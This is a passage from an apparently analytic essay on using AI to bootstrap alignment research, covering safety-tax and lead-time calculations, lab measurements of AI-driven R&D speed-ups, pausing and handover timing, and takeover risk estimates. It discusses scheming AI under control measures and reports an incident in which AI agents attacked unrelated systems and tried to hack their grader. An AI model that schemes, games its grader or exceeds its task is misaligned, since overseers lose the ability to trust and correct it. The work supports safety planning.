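Clymer describes a chain of simulated experts, each helping to create one that could work for longer. He accepts that the chain would be inefficient and offers it to show how trust could carry over when each step is small. The simulated experts could watch for signs of decline, and a varied group might notice one another's faults because its members would fail in different ways. This is a proposal for lowering r, and Clymer says he doesn't know whether it would work. The coding agents that shared nearly all their mistakes are a reason for doubt, though they were copies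 of a single model and Clymer has a more varied group in mind.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also argue that an AI capable of solving alignment would already be too dangerous to trust with the job. One response is Carlsmith's intermediate system, which would be at the level of top human experts. Greenblatt and Stastny likewise recommend deferring to the least capable AI that can do the work. They think it could run more than 30 times as fast as a person, so it wouldn't need to be more intelligent than the best experts. The disagreement is partly about whether an AI can be capable enough to help without being too dangerous to use. Claude Sonnet 5's work on Claude Opus 4.8 can't settle this, because it covered only well-defined problems.

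Dickens's objection to using an untried method on a problem of unknown difficulty applies however the method might fail. Dickens thinks people should expect such problems to be harder, and such methods less effective, than they seem. Dickens compares AI developers to engineers who plan to land on the Moon with wooden rockets and are reassured by having switched from maple to oak.

Early success might not show whether errors will level off or keep growing. With an r of 0.8, the error of the first successor is 1.8, and with an r of 1.1 it is 2.1. A developer with imprecise tests could easily confuse the two, although the error eventually levels off when r is 0.8 and passes 10 at the seventh successor when r is 1.1. Dickens's argument doesn't show that r is above 1, but it does put the burden of proof on the developer, who may not find out whether it is until several generations later.

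Redwood Research's Greenblatt and Stastny accept much of this. They write that deferring to AI in a rush "poses huge risks" and that more time for safety work would be much better. They defend rushed deferral only as probably the best strategy if developers can't get that time. Dickens thinks AI companies that hold this view should say so whenever they publish their plans, because presenting the plan as sound makes it harder for everyone to agree to slow down.

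## How much time can one generation buy for the next?

How much time a developer can spare for safety work depends on its lead time, which is how long it could stand still before a rival caught up. We can treat the lead like the balance of an account:

lead after a generation = lead before it + time bought − safety tax

The safety tax is the time a developer needs to align generation N+1 beyond the time needed to build it. In this equation, buying time means delay, such as holding rivals back with a treaty. Generation N can also buy time in another sense, by getting more safety work done per month, which reduces the safety tax.

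Suppose a developer starts with a six-month lead and spends three extra months aligning each generation. The table shows how many months of lead it has left.

| Delay bought per generation | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 month | 4 | 2 | 0 | – |
| 2 months | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 months | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 |

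A developer that buys one month per generation runs out of lead after three generations, while one that buys three months can keep going. Once the lead is gone, the developer has to skip some safety work or let a rival overtake it.

The tax probably won't stay the same. If it halved with each generation, it would total six months, and the original lead would be enough for any number of generations even if the developer secured no delay. If it rose by half with each generation, the lead would run out during the second. The tax also includes repairs. At the earlier example's rate of 2.3 repairs in ten generations, repairs that took a month each would add about a week per generation.

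A developer that only breaks even on average can still run out of lead, so it needs some reserve for bad luck. Suppose N buys six months of delay half the time and nothing the other half. The average is three months, but the lead runs out within two generations 25% of the time, and within ten generations 55% of the time.

### The race between two feedback loops

The size of the tax depends on how well safety work keeps up with capability work. Carlsmith describes this as a race between two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI speeds up its own development. In the safety loop, developers use AI they can already keep safe to improve alignment methods, judge risks more accurately and make it easier to hold back capability development. They can then safely use more capable AI, which does more safety work.

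People lose control if the capability loop produces systems that the safety loop hasn't yet made safe. Both loops use the same AI systems, so a better generation N speeds up whichever loop its developer assigns it to.

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to help enormously with safety but could not disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. It isn't clear that this range exists, and if it does, AI progress may pass through it too quickly for anyone to benefit. If the pace of progress doubles, a range that would have taken twelve months to cross takes six. Better precautions can widen the range, since an AI that could break into today's computer networks might be unable to break into networks that earlier AI had helped to secure.

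### Why speeding everything up may not help

Suppose AI works twenty times as fast as people and can take over 98% of capability work but only 90% of alignment work. People do the rest at their usual pace. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law for this kind of problem:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Here a is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster it does that share.

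Alignment work: 1 / (0.10 + 0.90/20) ≈ 6.9 times faster

Capability work: 1 / (0.02 + 0.98/20) ≈ 14.5 times faster

Although AI's shares of alignment and capability work are similar, alignment leaves people five times as much to do, and that human work limits how fast the whole effort can go. Faster AI wouldn't close the gap, because even if AI did its share instantly, alignment work would speed up 10 times and capability work 50 times.

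The next table adds this to the time account. At the old pace, the developer needs 12 months to build N+1 and 15 months to align it, and does both at once. It has a six-month lead and gets no delay. Its rivals speed up as much as it does, so they close the same gap in less time.

| Capability work | Alignment work | Months to build N+1 | Months to align N+1 | Safety tax | Lead | Generations the lead covers |
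|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | Old pace | 12 | 15 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 times | 2 times | 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 times | Old pace | 6 | 15 | 9 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 6 | 5 | 0 | 3 | No limit |
| 14.5 times | 6.9 times | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

When both kinds of work double in pace, the lead still covers two generations, but everything happens in half the time. That leaves half as much time for anything that stays at a human pace, such as passing laws or negotiating treaties.

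In the bottom row, alignment research is almost seven times as fast as it used to be, yet the lead doesn't cover even one generation. The tax has still fallen from three months to just under six weeks, so a delay that applied to everyone could be much shorter than it would be without AI's help.

The result depends heavily on the two shares, which nobody knows. Earlier sections gave reasons to expect people to remain a bottleneck in alignment, such as the difficulty of deciding what to measure. But a shortage of chips for large experiments could hold back capability research too. If the shortage kept 15% of capability work at the old pace, capability work as a whole would speed up only 5.2 times, less than alignment work does in the example.

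A developer that wants to speed up alignment research should look at reducing the work left for people. Raising AI's share of the work from 90% to 95% would make the research 10.3 times as fast as it would be without AI, compared with 9.2 times if the developer instead made the AI five times faster and kept its share at 90%.

### What AI companies measured in autumn 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published evidence about how much AI speeds up their research, and it doesn't agree.

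OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results varied widely between jobs. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). OpenAI's researchers are using the agents more. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valued that use at the prices outside customers pay, which measures how much AI the researchers use but not how much faster they work.

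Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (reported in Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers three things the company wants AI developers to track: the share of this work led by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides up its computing power.

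The evaluator METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. It looked at results for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*:

- Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace.
- Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4.
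- Growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI.
- METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its old level. But outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers.

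By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind. AI was automating some parts of the process, but people remained involved.

Commentators draw opposite conclusions from these figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's findings to mean that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people, could be less than a year away if the trend continues. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks data from inside the companies shows much slower progress. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark suggests that the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's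 (about 9 minutes).

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because METR's main figure measures how fast finished models improve on tasks with clear answers, while Naam's measures how reliably AI does a company's everyday research. Models could improve twice as fast even though agents fail at most long tasks, if researchers can quickly spot the failures and use the rest. Anthropic may also be further ahead, as some of Naam's critics suggest, but settling this would take data as detailed as OpenAI's, which Anthropic hasn't published.

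As a rough check, Amdahl's law implies that if Claude did its 26% of Anthropic's research instantly and gave no other help, the research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate implies a larger speedup from AI, around 1.7 times. If the 26% figure and METR's estimate are both right, much of the gain must come from AI helping with work that people still lead.

The headline figures describe AI research as a whole and don't compare the speed-up in alignment work with the speed-up in capability work, which is the most important number for alignment bootstrapping. If capability work at Anthropic and its rivals has really doubled in pace, alignment work has to double in pace too, just for a developer's lead to cover as many generations as before. The experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that AI can speed up some alignment work by much more than twofold, but only for failures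 that people already know how to measure.

A developer could also be slow to notice how fast the capability loop is going. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

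### How AI could delay the danger

Faster research reduces the tax, but a developer can also lengthen its lead. If a treaty halved its rivals' pace, a three-month lead would become six months. Researchers have suggested several ways AI could help bring about a delay, but there is much less evidence for these than for faster research.

One way AIs could buy time is by helping countries check that others are keeping a promise to slow down. Carlsmith mentions two possibilities, chips that monitor how people use them and inspections that could detect a forbidden project without exposing a country's secrets, but doesn't point to a working example. People already do a simpler kind of checking. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees.

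AI could also produce evidence that persuades people in power to slow down. Something like this happened in 2026, though the evidence came from an incident rather than from an AI's research. In the incident, which involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down. The other was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. Governments have moved more cautiously. The White House has backed embedded evaluators and set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, but neither measure slows AI development by itself.

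Another option is to make the world harder to attack. AI could find and fix weaknesses in software, or help develop faster tests for engineered diseases and better equipment to protect people from them. This wouldn't slow AI development, but it would raise the level of capability at which a rogue AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic tried this by giving selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, but nobody has shown how many months of safety such a head start provides.

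Greenblatt and Stastny add that AI could spread good alignment methods to other developers, which would make a rival's AI less of a threat. They also mention sabotaging foreign adversaries, and Carlsmith mentions cyberattacks that shut down dangerous projects. Sabotage and cyberattacks might buy the most time, but a developer would have to trust N with the same abilities that would make a scheming AI dangerous. An attack could also provoke a conflict that loses more time than the attack gains.

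### Anthropic delays its next model

The clearest example of a developer choosing to wait came on November 30, 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic didn't need any help from AI to delay it.

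Anthropic delayed training its latest model because it had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. It wanted to use the delay mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary.

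The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models' capabilities to projects such as alignment, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for capability research. Amodei calls this wait an experiment and would like the law to require 60 to 90 days.

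Amodei considers a six-week pause in pretraining a substantial sacrifice because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He doesn't want to stop altogether, partly because he is concerned that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.

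A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the company would be taking a big risk by lying so publicly, since an employee might expose it. Outsiders can't rule out the first commenter's explanation, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic moved 100 people to safety work. Even if they did that work only for the six weeks, it would add up to more than eleven person-years.

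### Why six weeks may amount to two or three days

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that delaying a training run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks this is probably a slight underestimate.

The main reason is that Anthropic's research and development continues during the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) likewise notes that the delay applies only to pretraining. Researchers can still look for better algorithms, run smaller experiments and improve existing models. The delayed run can use what they learn, so the model may arrive later but be better than it would have been. As a simple illustration, if 95% of the progress towards dangerous capabilities came from work that continued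 during the delay, postponing the rest by 42 days would delay those capabilities by about two days.

Waiting periods gain more time, according to the same forecasters, because in every cycle of the capability loop, generation N can't help build N+1 until the wait is over. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout rapid acceleration, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. The last two figures assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. All these figures are medians with wide ranges, from a forecasting model that nobody has been able to test on a real slowdown.

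Lifland's estimate is hard to reconcile with Amodei's description of the delay as very substantial. If the delay sets Anthropic's capabilities back by only a few days, it uses up only a few days of the company's lead. Anthropic might still lose customers because they would have to wait longer for a new model.

The delay still has some use despite its small effect on capabilities. Anthropic gets six more weeks to secure the weights before there is a new model to steal, and to improve its alignment methods before it applies them. A developer in this position can, with little sacrifice, do more safety work before one particular model arrives, but it shouldn't expect to have much more time before the later, more dangerous ones.

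### The safety tax after handover

Redwood Research's Greenblatt and Stastny ask how large the safety tax would be after handover. They define it as the effort needed to keep AI systems aligned, wise and competent, divided by the effort needed to make them more capable. The tax could be close to zero if researchers find methods that keep working as AI improves, or it could be 1,000%, meaning safety takes ten times as much effort as capability.

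The ratio is easy to convert into time if the AI systems have a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose reaching the next important level of capability takes three months when they work on nothing else.

| Safety tax as a share of capability work | Extra time needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 days |
| 33% | 1 month |
| 100% | 3 months |
| 1,000% | 30 months |

The tax can be smaller if an AI accepts more risk, and it may be larger if the AI starts out badly suited to the job. For example, if nobody trusts a single AI to check a piece of research, several may have to check it, which takes more computing power and therefore more time. The AI systems might not know how large the tax needs to be, because it is hard to tell when an AI is aligned and wise enough.

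Greenblatt and Stastny expect the tax to become small eventually. They think safety work benefits more from extra thinking, and less from extra computing power, than capability work does. As AI makes thinking more plentiful, safety work should therefore get easier relative to capability work. This trend is the opposite of the one in the example with shares of 90% and 98%, and there isn't yet enough evidence to choose between them.

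They also point out that the AI systems don't need the whole lead at the start, because they can buy more delay along the way, for instance by persuading governments or coordinating with other countries, if they do so fast enough to keep up with the tax. This helps explain the estimate of over 90% success with about a month of lead. In the table, a month covers a tax of only about 33%, so success would depend on a low tax or on the AI systems being good at buying delay.

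Greenblatt and Stastny put a question mark after this judgement, which applies only after a good start. If the chance of a good start were 50%, the overall chance of success would be about 45%, plus the chance of succeeding despite a bad start.

### Plans A to E

How long a developer has before handover depends largely on politics. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations, ordered from the most political will to the least.

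| Plan | Who makes time for safety | How much time | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, through strong cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and advance AI slowly |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Concentrate on safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months, from its own lead | Work on misalignment and hand over quickly, perhaps in a makeshift way |
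| D | A small team inside a company | Very little | Use limited computing power to get safety research out of AI and prepare for handover |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Try to build political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are also personal judgements, made in October 2025, around when the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic began.

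Time probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 7% and 75%. In a world with enough political will for Plan A, people would also spend more on safety, share more information and take fewer risks. Giving a careless company ten years might therefore reduce the risk by much less than the gap between the two figures. The 75% figure is also consistent with the estimate of over 90% success, since hardly anybody would be working to ensure a good start under Plan E.

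Suppose each generation has a tax of three months and N provides one month of delay, as in the second row of the first table. Plan C's lead would then cover one to four generations, Plan B's time six to eighteen, and Plan A's about sixty. Greenblatt still thinks most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, where the people and leaders of AI companies matter most.

Amodei believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. Others think a company's lead could never be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI's help, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so in Lifland's view the time would have to come from an international agreement.

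## When should developers pause, and when should they hand over to AI?

Before handover, a developer can still reject an AI's work, retrain the AI or go back to human research. Afterwards, it may be unable to do any of these. Handover is like exercising a financial option, because the developer gains whatever the AI can achieve unsupervised but gives up the chance to decide later with better evidence. The months just before handover are the last good opportunity to collect that evidence, so lead time may be best spent then.

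### A plan for a developer with a short lead

The most detailed advice on timing comes from a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, two of its authors, wrote the supplement, an alignment roadmap, mainly for a world without such a deal. They assume that a responsible company leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months and would accept large costs to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. They call the roadmap a very rough draft. It has four phases:

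1. The company prepares, until AI makes its research staff about three times as productive.
2. It uses AI for safety work, under measures meant to prevent serious harm even if the AI is scheming. Researchers call such measures AI control.
3. It stops raising general capabilities once AI reaches the lowest level that could take over both AI research and safety research. It then spends most of its lead making AI at that level trustworthy.
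4. It hands over while it still has some lead left.

The threshold for pausing depends only on an AI's capability. An AI can reach it even if its developer has no good reason to trust it, and the pause gives the developer time to find out whether trust is justified.

Greenblatt and Larsen would keep some lead in reserve because the AI will need time after handover to align its own successors, which is another instance of the safety tax. How much to keep is a matter of judgement. There is more reason to pause for longer if the AI shows signs of scheming, and less if a rival is close behind.

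### Why wait until the threshold?

A developer that pauses later has better AI to help with safety work and can study systems more like the ones it will have to trust. This argument for waiting depends on control keeping the danger fairly low until the pause.

The answer also depends on what happens to the lead. In one rough estimate from the roadmap, if AI speeds up capability research by a factor of *a*, it speeds up safety research by a factor of *a* to the power of 0.6. Suppose a company can pause for five months at today's pace of progress. The table shows how much safety work it would get done, in months of work at a human pace.

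| Speed-up of capability work when the pause starts | Speed-up of safety work | Work done if the pause still lasts 5 months | Work done if rivals speed up equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.9 times | 10 | 3.2 |
| 15 times | 5.1 times | 25 | 1.7 |
| 40 times | 9.1 times | 46 | 1.1 |

If the lead stays the same length, pausing later is much better. If rivals' own AI speeds them up just as much, the lead shrinks faster than safety work accelerates, and pausing later gets less done. The real situation is probably between these two cases, because a rival that is behind also has weaker AI. A company that keeps its best models and methods to itself therefore has a stronger case for a late pause than one whose rivals can quickly copy them.

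Greenblatt and Larsen give several reasons to pause before the threshold. Control might fail sooner than expected, or the company might have a large enough lead to stop twice. Another reason is poor security. If rivals advance mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, slowing down would barely shrink the leader's lead, because it would slow them too.

Going past the threshold makes sense if safety research is limited by the AI's ability rather than by people's ability to check its work. They doubt this will happen because they expect human understanding to be the bottleneck, in which case a smarter AI would spend longer waiting for its reviewers. A company might also go further if it had a method it was confident would prevent scheming at higher capability levels, or if it needed more capable AI for something other than handover.

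Nobody knows where the threshold is, so a company could easily pass it without noticing. Larsen estimates with 80% confidence that AI would be speeding up AI research by a factor of 5 to 100 at that point.

### Handing over on purpose

The roadmap's default is to hand over at the same level of capability, after improving the AI's weakest relevant skills and testing its alignment. A developer could test the AI on research it hasn't seen. The developer could also have it design a rocket without test flights, then build the rocket to see whether the AI's judgement was sound.

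Redwood Research's Greenblatt and Stastny would hand over fully to AI only when their best guess was that this was better than the alternatives. They warn that, as time runs out, they could reach this point while handover is still extremely risky.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to do roughly the opposite of what they recommend. Companies will probably raise capabilities too quickly and put off handover because it sounds frightening. Once people are too slow to follow what the AI systems are doing, such a company will have handed over to them without deciding to.

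Even if a company followed the plan, Greenblatt and Larsen think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome. They recommend the plan only as a way to use limited time. This is compatible with the estimate of over 90% success after a good start, but together the two estimates limit how likely a good start can be. If takeover is more likely than not, and a good start leads to success 90% of the time, the chance of a good start is at most about 56%.

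### The case for early handover

The argument for handing over early starts from how much thinking remains to be done. In one reconstruction of Greenblatt's reasoning, a rival is three months away from AI that rapidly improves itself. To deal with this safely, the leading company might need breakthroughs that would take researchers 25 to 125 years at a human pace, which is 100 to 500 times as long as it has.

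To check the AI's work properly, people have to learn its new methods and follow its reasoning, which is nearly as hard as doing the research. The reconstruction's guess is that supervised AI could speed up the work about 10 times, but not 100 times. Unsupervised AI could think 50 times as fast as people. Having 100,000 AI workers instead of 1,000 people might add another factor of 10 to 20, and working around the clock a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these would speed up the work 1,500 to 3,000 times, so only unsupervised AI could finish in time.

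Nobody would be supervising the AI, so the company needs one that isn't scheming. It should choose the weakest AI that can do the job, because tests are more likely to expose a weaker schemer. Stopping early also leaves more of the company's lead for testing. A company that delays may have so little time left that it needs a more capable AI, and training that AI uses up still more of its lead.

### Which premise matters most?

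This argument depends mostly on the estimate of the workload. The next table shows how much AI would have to speed up the research to finish it in time.

| Work needed at a human pace | 3 months available | 12 months | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 10 times | 2.5 times | No speed-up | No speed-up |
| 25 years | 100 times | 25 times | 8 times | 2.5 times |
| 125 years | 500 times | 125 times | 42 times | 12.5 times |

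If supervised AI can speed up the work tenfold, a company with three months needs to hand over only if the work would take more than two and a half years without that speedup. With three years, people could stay in charge even if the work would otherwise take 25 years. The figures of 25 and 125 years are guesses, and the case for early handover is much weaker if they are ten times too high.

A large workload also makes it harder to believe that handover would succeed. To finish 125 years of work in three months, the AI would have to do almost all of it far faster than humans could. If just 0.2% of the work, such as a slow experiment or a negotiation, had to happen at a human pace, that part would take the whole three months. The argument for handover is strongest if the remaining problems can be solved almost entirely by thinking.

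The choice also depends on how well the company can rule out scheming. Suppose handover to a scheming AI always ends in catastrophe, and handover to an honest one still fails 10% of the time. Supervision reduces the danger from a scheming AI to 5%, but the work doesn't get done, which leaves the company exposed to external risk. If there is a 20% chance that the AI is scheming, handover is safer only when external risk exceeds about 27%. That threshold falls to 14% if the chance of scheming is 5%, and rises to 54% if it is 50%. A company therefore needs to compare two probabilities that it can't measure well, and it still needs to test for scheming even when there is a persuasive case that a rival is dangerous.

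### Reasons to keep people in charge longer

A company that keeps supervising its AI also gains time in which it might get lucky. A rival might suffer a setback, governments might intervene, or an incident might persuade everyone to slow down. If the company hands over to a scheming AI in the first month of a six-month lead, it loses five months in which one of these could have happened. The argument for early handover omits this benefit because it treats a catastrophe as equally bad whenever it occurs.

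It also assumes that larger models are more likely to scheme, which may be wrong. Training on faulty tasks that reward cheating could be one way models develop bad motives. A model that needs fewer examples could train on a small set of carefully checked tasks, and might be safer than a weaker model trained on millions of unchecked ones.

Regardless of when developers should pause or hand over, researchers could help by making AI better at strategy, philosophy and other subjects where answers are hard to check. Companies have less commercial reason to work on these skills than on coding. If AI acquired them at a lower level of general capability, a company could hand over to a weaker and probably safer system. The same skills might also help an AI reason about its own goals and plan a deception, so the benefit depends on how much they also improve its ability to scheme.

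### Alternatives to handover

**A long pause.** In the main scenario of *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) dates to July 9, governments provide time that a company can't. Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified deal between the US and China to prevent runaway AI progress. Developers pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts, and the pause continues if alignment is still unsolved. This approach keeps the option to stop open the longest, but only while the agreement holds. Carlsmith warns in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that international restraint could concentrate power or give an unwise advantage to authoritarian governments.

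**Human enhancement.** People could also try to become capable enough to do the research themselves. According to the roadmap, the most promising route is whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. This might take three to five years with powerful AI and perhaps trillions of dollars, though confidence in that estimate is very low. Greenblatt and Larsen consider this route almost hopeless for a company with a lead of months.

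The leading company could stop advancing its AI, let a rival pass it, put all its resources into safety, and offer the rival its methods. Giving up its lead would show governments that it was serious about safety. But the rival might use the methods badly or not at all, and chief executives rarely give up a lead by choice. Greenblatt and Larsen think companies are unlikely to do this, but they find it quite plausible that it will look like the obviously moral choice in hindsight.

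### Bostrom's model of when to launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks what timing would be best for people who are already alive, whereas safety researchers mostly ask how to minimise the risk of catastrophe. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. Bostrom therefore compares developing it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

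The simplest version of the model has only two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. People have 40 years left on average without it. If it goes well, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years more. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that everyone dies. This holds whenever x is below about 97%. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

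Waiting becomes attractive once safety research can lower the risk. Bostrom supposes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying of other causes. From these assumptions, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p\* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and λ is the rate at which risk declines. At this point, delaying launch for another year of safety work would save as many life-years as it would lose.

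| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

When safety research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and when it is fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits are best at intermediate speeds, and only when the starting risk is high. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best wait, because much of AI's benefit lies centuries away. For example, if the starting risk is 50% and safety progress is 1% a year, a discount rate of 3% a year raises the best wait from nothing to 29 years.

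A more detailed version separates the time before such a system exists from the time between building and deploying it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have the real system to study. In one scenario, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first three and a half months, then 25% for a year, then 5%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts about 1.3 years and roughly halves it. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", since it can even be worth speeding up the first period to reach the second sooner, then pausing before deployment.

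When developers can run safety tests, the best plan is to launch superintelligence sooner after good results and later after bad ones, rather than on a fixed date. In one scenario, tests lengthened the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, they shortened the wait by two years and slightly raised the risk. Testing improved the expected outcome in both scenarios, but only if the decision-maker was willing to act on the results.

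Bostrom prefers a voluntary pause by the leading developer to a government ban, because the voluntary pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. A ban could last too long, drive development into secret or military projects, or create a powerful system of enforcement. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully, but a pause that ends automatically may end before the system is safe.

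### The cost of delay in the model

The short waits depend partly on a simplification. To match an average of 40 remaining years of life, the model gives everybody the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. Most deaths actually occur in old age, and the 170,000 people who die each day add up to only about 0.76% of the world's population each year. The model therefore makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it is. With the real death rate, the best wait when risk starts at 20% and yearly progress is 10% is roughly ten years rather than eight months.

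Other objections concern which values the model includes. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that people also care about their ageing parents, which favours speed, and that the paper examines one moral view that might form part of a more complete one. He doesn't endorse that view, all things considered.

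Another commenter notes that the simple model does not distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would reject the second as monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could rebuild. Bostrom answers that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. That is a fair reading of the paper, but it also means the figure cannot justify a launch.

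### When future generations count

Even a little concern for future people makes the wait much longer. The same commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% each year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Those people's life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

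Suppose instead that only humanity's survival matters. Bostrom cites an earlier model by Binder (2021) in which the downside of waiting is the chance that some other catastrophe ends humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the best wait in the same example is about 29 years; at 1% a year, it is about 8 years. Above about 2.6% a year, launching immediately is better, at a 20% risk.

A rival about to launch something more dangerous could easily push the figure above 2.6%. A company might then hurry even if it cared only about future generations, which is the situation the roadmap addresses. But if risk fell at a yearly rate of 70% just after the company built the system, as in Bostrom's scenario, waiting would be worthwhile until the outside danger reached about 26% a year. A short pause at the threshold can therefore make sense under pressure that would rule out a long one. A long pause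 would be worthwhile only if somebody reduced the danger from rivals, as the US and China do in *AI 2040*.

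## Will developers stop when a stage goes badly?

A developer may know when it should pause and still carry on. In the earlier worked example, building in stages beat going straight to the final system only if the developer would stop after a bad result at least about 39% of the time. A close rival or its own staff could make the developer unwilling to stop.

### How a rival makes waiting less valuable

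Waiting is worthwhile only if the opportunity will still be there afterwards. In Dixit and Pindyck's factory example, building at once was worth $600 and waiting a year was worth about $773. But if a rival had more than about a 22% chance of taking the whole market during that year, the firm would do better to build at once.

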